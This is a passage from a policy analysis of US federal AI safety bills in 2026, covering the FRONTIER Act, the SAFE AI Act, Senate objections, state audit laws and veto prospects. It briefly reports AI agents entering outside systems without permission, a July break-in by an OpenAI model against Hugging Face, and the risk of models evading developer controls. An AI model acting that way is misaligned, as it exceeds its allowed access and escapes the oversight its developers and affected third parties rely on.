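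A few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also promised outside evaluators access from inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar promises. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

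The essay increased interest in federal rules in general more than in this bill. The FRONTIER Act would not limit how fast a company improves its models, and it would let the government stop a model only in an emergency. Amodei's promise about evaluators more closely matches the bill's outside assessments by IVOs. He did not set out his own proposals for legislation until November.

OpenAI's pause supports both sides of the argument over regulation. It shows that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product without a legal order. But the decision was OpenAI's alone to make or reverse, and its competitors had no duty to follow.

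A voluntary slowdown also has a legal problem. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed class action in which four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini accuse the companies behind those products of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Whether or not the users are right, the case gives companies a reason to prefer a statute, because competitors who all obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

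### Trahan's case and the Republican leaders' answer

Trahan used the new attention to promote the bill. On September 15 she spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human AI Assembly, where other speakers included the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders. She said her bill should "just be the start", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). She also argued that the public could follow the government's work on AI safety more easily if Commerce, and not the national security agencies, were in charge of it, as the bill proposes.

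The day before, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's work on AI. He did not endorse the bill, but his tone was warmer than that of his AI commission's co-chairs, who had rejected her draft in June. Roll Call found that some safety advocates and certain Democrats still disliked the bill because of its preemption clause. The same article described the bill as blocking state laws on AI development for three years, but that clause was in the June draft. The sponsors had replaced it in July with a narrower one that has no end date, so some of the article's readers may have been judging a provision that was no longer in the bill.

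Obernolte appeared that month on a panel at a wireless industry conference with Chris Lehane of OpenAI and Sam Liccardo, the California Democrat who had balked at preemption in June. None of the major AI companies appears to have centered its response to the September incidents on the FRONTIER Act. Their main public commitments were voluntary.

Johnson thought that was enough. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on September 15, adding that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development. The FRONTIER Act contains no moratorium, so his objection does not apply to most of it.

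Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The bill would have restricted some of that power by requiring the president to follow its emergency procedure, and a White House content with its existing powers had little reason to accept that limit.

### How single objections stopped two Senate bills

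In September, two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a committee vote or a recorded vote unless any senator objects. A bill blocked by an objection can still go through committee and then to the full Senate, where it usually needs 60 votes to advance.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the first attempt on September 16. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) identifies his bill as the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required AI companies to have a way to shut down a rogue system. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul wanted to hear from people in the industry and hold a debate first. He told reporters that regulating "an entire industry" in a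 single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything.

Warner tried on September 29 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to:

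- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner's July proposal had only a voluntary system for reporting incidents, but within ten weeks he had moved towards mandatory rules. His new bill would require developers to give the government early access to models before release, which Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter about most incident reports, which would be due within 72 hours.

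Ted Cruz objected to Warner's request. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

Paul's objection was mainly about procedure. Cruz's is more useful for judging the FRONTIER Act's chances because he explained what a bill would need to win his support. The FRONTIER Act blocks some state rules and gives private assessors much of the work that Warner would give to a board. But it also gives the Commerce Secretary an emergency power over models, and its preemption clause would leave most state rules in place. Cruz might well have asked Obernolte and Trahan for changes on both points.

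Cruz was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that is probably this bill. The draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

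The draft suggests that some Republicans would accept a power to stop dangerous models if they got preemption in return, roughly the deal Obernolte and Trahan had made. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said the senators did not yet have a bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Two weeks earlier, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) had described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut".

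Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, continued to press for a vote on their bill for an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The competing bills showed that interest in AI safety had spread, but they also divided its supporters.

### The accord of September 29

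On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House. Afterwards he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Lau and colleagues, participating companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

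These promises overlap with the FRONTIER Act, but under the bill the government would license the IVOs and receive their reports. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks a promise mainly risks embarrassment. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of profit. Trump, asked a similar question, called the executives "outstanding people".

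The accord gave Republican leaders a reason to wait. Johnson praised the industry's principles that day and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate". But Roll Call reported that the signatories agreed Congress or regulators might eventually have good reason to make the steps legally binding. Two weeks earlier, the Republican senator Thom Tillis had proposed much the same sequence, in which the industry would design its own rules and Congress would then write some of them into law.

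The accord could therefore make a later statute easier to pass. In June the trade association NetChoice objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The largest companies now find it harder to oppose outside audits in principle, since they have promised to hire outside auditors. They could still argue about licensing, penalties and what an auditor may see.

They also had a political reason to keep talking to Democrats. Industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their welcome at the White House, according to Gold (2026) in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*.

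### California's new laws on evaluators and auditors

While the bill waited in committee, California enacted its own AI laws. In early September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates one for registering AI auditors. That month he also signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to undergo outside child safety audits, among other duties.

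The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. The effect on California would depend mainly on who has obligations under each law.

| State rule | Who has the duty | Likely result under the July clause |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813: certification of evaluators | Evaluators who want certification | Preserved |
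| AB 1405: registration of auditors | Auditors | Preserved |
| SB 1119: child safety audits | Companion chatbot operators | Preserved, because of the exception for minors |
| A future rule that developers hire a certified evaluator to assess catastrophic risk | AI developers | Blocked |

A company could still challenge the first two laws if they limited its choice of auditor. If California allowed only registered firms to audit AI companies, for example, a developer that wanted to hire an unregistered firm for the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit could argue that the registration rule was in effect a new obligation on it. The state would have a good reply, since the clause refers to obligations on developers and doesn't mention their auditors.

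The two systems for IVOs could operate side by side, but an evaluator certified by California would still need a federal license from the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act.

The fourth row matters most for California's plans. SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, does not require outside audits, so certified evaluators have no guaranteed customers. The obvious next step would be to require frontier developers to hire them, much as Illinois already requires an independent auditor. The FRONTIER Act would let California keep its system for approving evaluators but forbid it to impose that requirement.

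Bullock had predicted that states would keep building on their first frontier safety laws, and SB 813 and AB 1405 fit that prediction. Because of them, California would lose more under the July clause than it would have when Obernolte and Trahan wrote it. While the bill remained in committee, it did not prevent the state's legislature from adding an audit requirement in 2027.

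## After the November election: Trahan's revisions and the next Congress

Democrats won control of the next Congress on November 3, 2026. On November 19, Trahan withdrew the concession on state laws that had made her deal with Obernolte possible. Her revised FRONTIER Act is stricter on companies than the July bill and would let states impose even stricter rules, but by early December no Republican had formally signed on to it.

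### The new majorities

Democrats take over the House and Senate when the new Congress begins on January 3. Until then, Republicans keep the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote.

A party usually makes its most senior member on a committee the chair, although the party's members must approve the choice. By that custom, Frank Pallone is in line to replace Brett Guthrie at House Energy and Commerce, the main committee for the FRONTIER Act. Zoe Lofgren is in line to chair the Science Committee, which shares jurisdiction over the bill. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell would succeed Ted Cruz at the Commerce Committee.

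Cantwell said this autumn that she objected to preemption under a weak federal standard, which leaves some room for a deal. Pallone has said little in public about Trahan's proposals. A dispute over a new Senate committee for AI makes it harder to predict which committee would handle a bill there, since the new one could take the subject from Commerce.

The election strengthened Democrats' bargaining position. In June, a Democrat who wanted binding rules for AI companies needed a Republican chairman to schedule a markup, and had to accept preemption in return. From January, Democrats can hold the markup themselves, but they will still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump's signature.

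### What Trahan changed

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of the new version and said the full bill text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The wording will matter because much of the argument over the earlier versions was about a few words, such as "specifically regulating" in June and "new" in July.

The largest change in the November version is that the federal rules become a minimum standard, so stronger state laws would survive. Unions, consumer groups and many Democrats had demanded this since the spring. In July the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defended a clause that "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", meaning that states would have lost their powers only where the federal government took over the work.

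A floor also reduces a risk that *Congress moves at tech pace* raised about the July bill. The commentary called displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal rules might not survive review. Under the November version, state duties would remain in force if a court struck down the federal ones.

Trahan's revisions would also guarantee evaluators access to the companies they assess and let the government choose which evaluator a company gets. The June draft already gave independent verification organizations (IVOs) access, so government assignment is the more important addition. It addresses Bullock's worry about lenient auditors, because a company can't shop for one if an official picks its evaluator. How much this helps depends on how often officials use the power and on who pays the evaluators.

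Officials could also order a company to correct problems. This fills the gap that Bullock and Fathom both pointed out between a recommendation that a company could ignore and an emergency order. For example, if an IVO found that a developer protected its model weights poorly, officials could order it to fix this without waiting until a catastrophe was imminent.

Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the current proposals, with "no binding federal safety standards". An official who ordered a correction would therefore have no fixed federal safety level to enforce, which could make the order easier to challenge.

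A new Office of AI Security would run the system. This answers a complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post about the July bill. The post pointed out that the bill gave an Under Secretary nearly all the work but had no section setting up an office. Its writer expected little from CAISI after Chris Fall and Paul Christiano left, but would have been surprised if a new Commerce office did better. A name and a legal basis solve only part of that problem, because the office will also need money and people who understand frontier models.

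Finally, companies would have to report more kinds of incidents. Disclosures in the summer and autumn that AI agents had entered outside systems without permission made this change easy to defend. Trahan could also fix the apparent drafting mistake in the 24-hour rule for urgent incidents.

### Obernolte and the other sponsors

Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking, but Hashim and colleagues report that he is "not formally on the new bill". They also describe a rival proposal as the only bipartisan one, which means Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, the other two Republicans behind the July bill, have not joined the revision either.

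H.R. 9925 is Obernolte's bill, and it still contains the July clause on state laws because Trahan's summary doesn't change its text. To put her revisions into legislation, she would have to persuade the Energy and Commerce Committee to amend the bill at a markup or introduce her own.

To accept the November version, Obernolte would also have to give up all preemption of stronger state laws. He had already accepted a much narrower preemption clause in July. He might still want federal rules for their own sake, but he would need to give Republicans who care mainly about the states a reason to support them.

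### Illinois's law under the three versions

Illinois's SB 315 is the strictest of the three state frontier safety laws because it requires a yearly outside audit, so it is the best test of what each version would do.

| Illinois rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Blocked | Blocked | Survives where stronger than the federal rule |
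| Yearly outside audit | Blocked | Blocked | Survives where stronger |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Blocked, with a federal deadline of 15 days | Blocked, with a federal deadline of 72 hours | Survives where stronger |
| When Illinois could enforce its own rules again | Three years after enactment | Only if Congress changed the law | No interruption |

The audit row matters most for mid-sized companies. Elm, a hypothetical company, has trained a frontier model, had $700 million in revenue last year and spent $800 million on AI development over the past 36 months. Illinois would require Elm to hire an auditor from 2028. The June draft would have blocked that rule but required an IVO audit every six months, because Elm's revenue was above $500 million. The July bill would also have blocked the Illinois rule, but it would not have required a federal audit, because Elm's spending was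 below the $1 billion threshold. If Trahan keeps the July thresholds, Elm would face only the Illinois audit under the November version.

"Stronger" will need a definition, because a state law can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. Illinois requires audits less often than the July bill would have required IVO reports, but it requires them of more companies. If judges compared whole laws, they would have to decide which difference matters more. Comparing the laws rule by rule would be simpler, and a sentence saying that companies must obey both laws would be simplest.

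The overlap may be small for the largest developers, because Illinois would accept equally strict federal audits in place of its own rules. A company like Elm would not have that option, because no federal audit would apply to it.

### The SAFE AI Act

On the day Trahan published her summary, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. They published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

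Jacobs disagreed with Speaker Johnson's claim in September that AI companies could regulate themselves. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the proposal includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Maloy is a Republican, so Democrats are not alone in wanting to keep state AI laws.

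Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act stronger than both Trahan's revision and the MONITOR Act, a bill from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California.

| | FRONTIER Act, November | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
| Binding federal standard | None | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | A model needs approval before release |
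| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Republican sponsor | None | Maloy | None |

The main difference is that government staff would do the testing under the SAFE AI Act, before a company released a model or used it internally. This would avoid the conflict of interest in letting companies pay their own examiners, but the government would have to find enough experts to work inside every covered company. CAISI is small, so Congress would have to expand it quickly.

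The two House proposals include similar emergency powers. Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and the FRONTIER Act covers imminent catastrophic risk. But the SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so officials would not always have to show that a disaster was imminent.

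It would also go beyond the FRONTIER Act by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could probably have sued OpenAI over the July break-in.

CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. No version of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal included controls on the speed of development.

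The emergency power would start almost at once, but the bill's weak point is that most of its other rules would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill before adjourning, those rules would not begin until the middle of 2028. The text is also unfinished, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking expert advice and working with the committees responsible for the subject.

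### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's November proposal

AI companies were lobbying for their own versions. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

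That list of dangers is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's and leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, for example. Anthropic's draft would have relied on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them as long as the fee was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". The draft would also have preempted some state laws.

Hashim argued that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic answered that it had openly promoted these policies since June. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates reacted angrily.

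In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to the September essay. It calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Its testing proposal is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the FRONTIER Act, under which IVOs would visit laboratories and report but not necessarily work inside them.

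Amodei would also let the government block risky training. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop training too, but only after the Secretary had found an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's most unusual idea is to have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The FRONTIER Act has nothing similar. The nearest equivalent is the SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

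David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Anthropic's October draft gives the charge some support because it would have narrowed the government's power over the company's products and overridden some state laws.

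Sacks' charge fits the November plan less well. A compulsory wait would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Evaluators and paperwork are a heavier burden for small firms, but Congress can limit that with size thresholds, as every version of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal did. Sacks' objection matters more as a sign of how people close to the president may react to any bill the large AI companies support.

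### The routes still open

On December 5, the outgoing Congress had four weeks left. For the FRONTIER Act to pass as a separate bill in that time, two House committees would have to approve it or be bypassed, the full House would have to pass it, and the Senate would have to pass the same text. Guthrie had said in July that he wanted a workable AI framework by the end of the year, but the bill before him was the July version, and its leading Democrat now wanted something different. The Senate's quickest procedure fails if one member objects, as Kennedy and Warner found in September.

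AI legislation could pass faster as part of the annual defense bill. When negotiators from the two chambers write the final text, they can add provisions on other subjects, normally with the agreement of the leaders of the responsible committees, who for AI rules are Guthrie, Pallone, Cruz and Cantwell. Republican leaders tried to add preemption this way in 2025 but dropped it when it threatened support for the whole bill. Democrats are about to take the majority, so they have even less reason to accept preemption now, and Republicans have little reason to accept strict federal rules without it. A small, popular measure has a better chance. One candidate is Foushee and Obernolte's bill on CAISI, which the Science Committee approved unanimously.

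Bills not enacted by January 3 lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. That is the most promising route for Trahan's version, because a Democratic chair could schedule a markup and Democrats could pass it in the House by a simple majority. In an article for Transformer's series on the 2028 election, Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until then to deliver the safeguards voters want.

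Democrats will first have to choose among Trahan's bill, the SAFE AI Act, Schiff's licensing bill, and the framework that the House Democrats' AI commission promised by the end of the year. Members could combine the three bills, because all of them would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and preserve stronger state laws. Deciding between private and government evaluators will be harder.

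Any of them will also need Republican votes in the Senate. If Democrats held 51 seats, for example, they would need nine Republicans to end debate. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act and a second article in the Transformer series suggest where some of those votes might come from. The article is by Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and it urges his party to respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

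### What a veto would mean

Trump remains president until January 2029. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A 51-seat Democratic majority would then need 16 Republican senators, instead of the nine needed to end a filibuster. If a bill reached him after about December 22, late in the lame-duck session, he could block it by leaving it unsigned until Congress ended, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

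Trump has not said what he would do with a bill that leaves state laws in place, but such a bill would deny him the single national standard he has sought for more than a year. But he no longer seems opposed to oversight itself. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The revised FRONTIER Act would make a similar requirement law. Trump might object more to the July bill's rule that even a president must follow its emergency procedure, if Trahan has kept that rule.

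Democrats could try to protect a bill from a veto by attaching it to one that Trump needs, but he might veto that too. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him.

A veto would not restore preemption. California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their frontier safety laws as they took effect, and other states could pass more. The country would go without the federal audits, the incident reports and the power to order corrections, while companies would still face different rules in different states. A veto would therefore be of limited use to Republicans who want a single national standard. They would do better to use the threat of a veto to bargain for a narrow limit on state laws, such as the July clause. Democrats would then have to decide how much to concede to get the bill signed.
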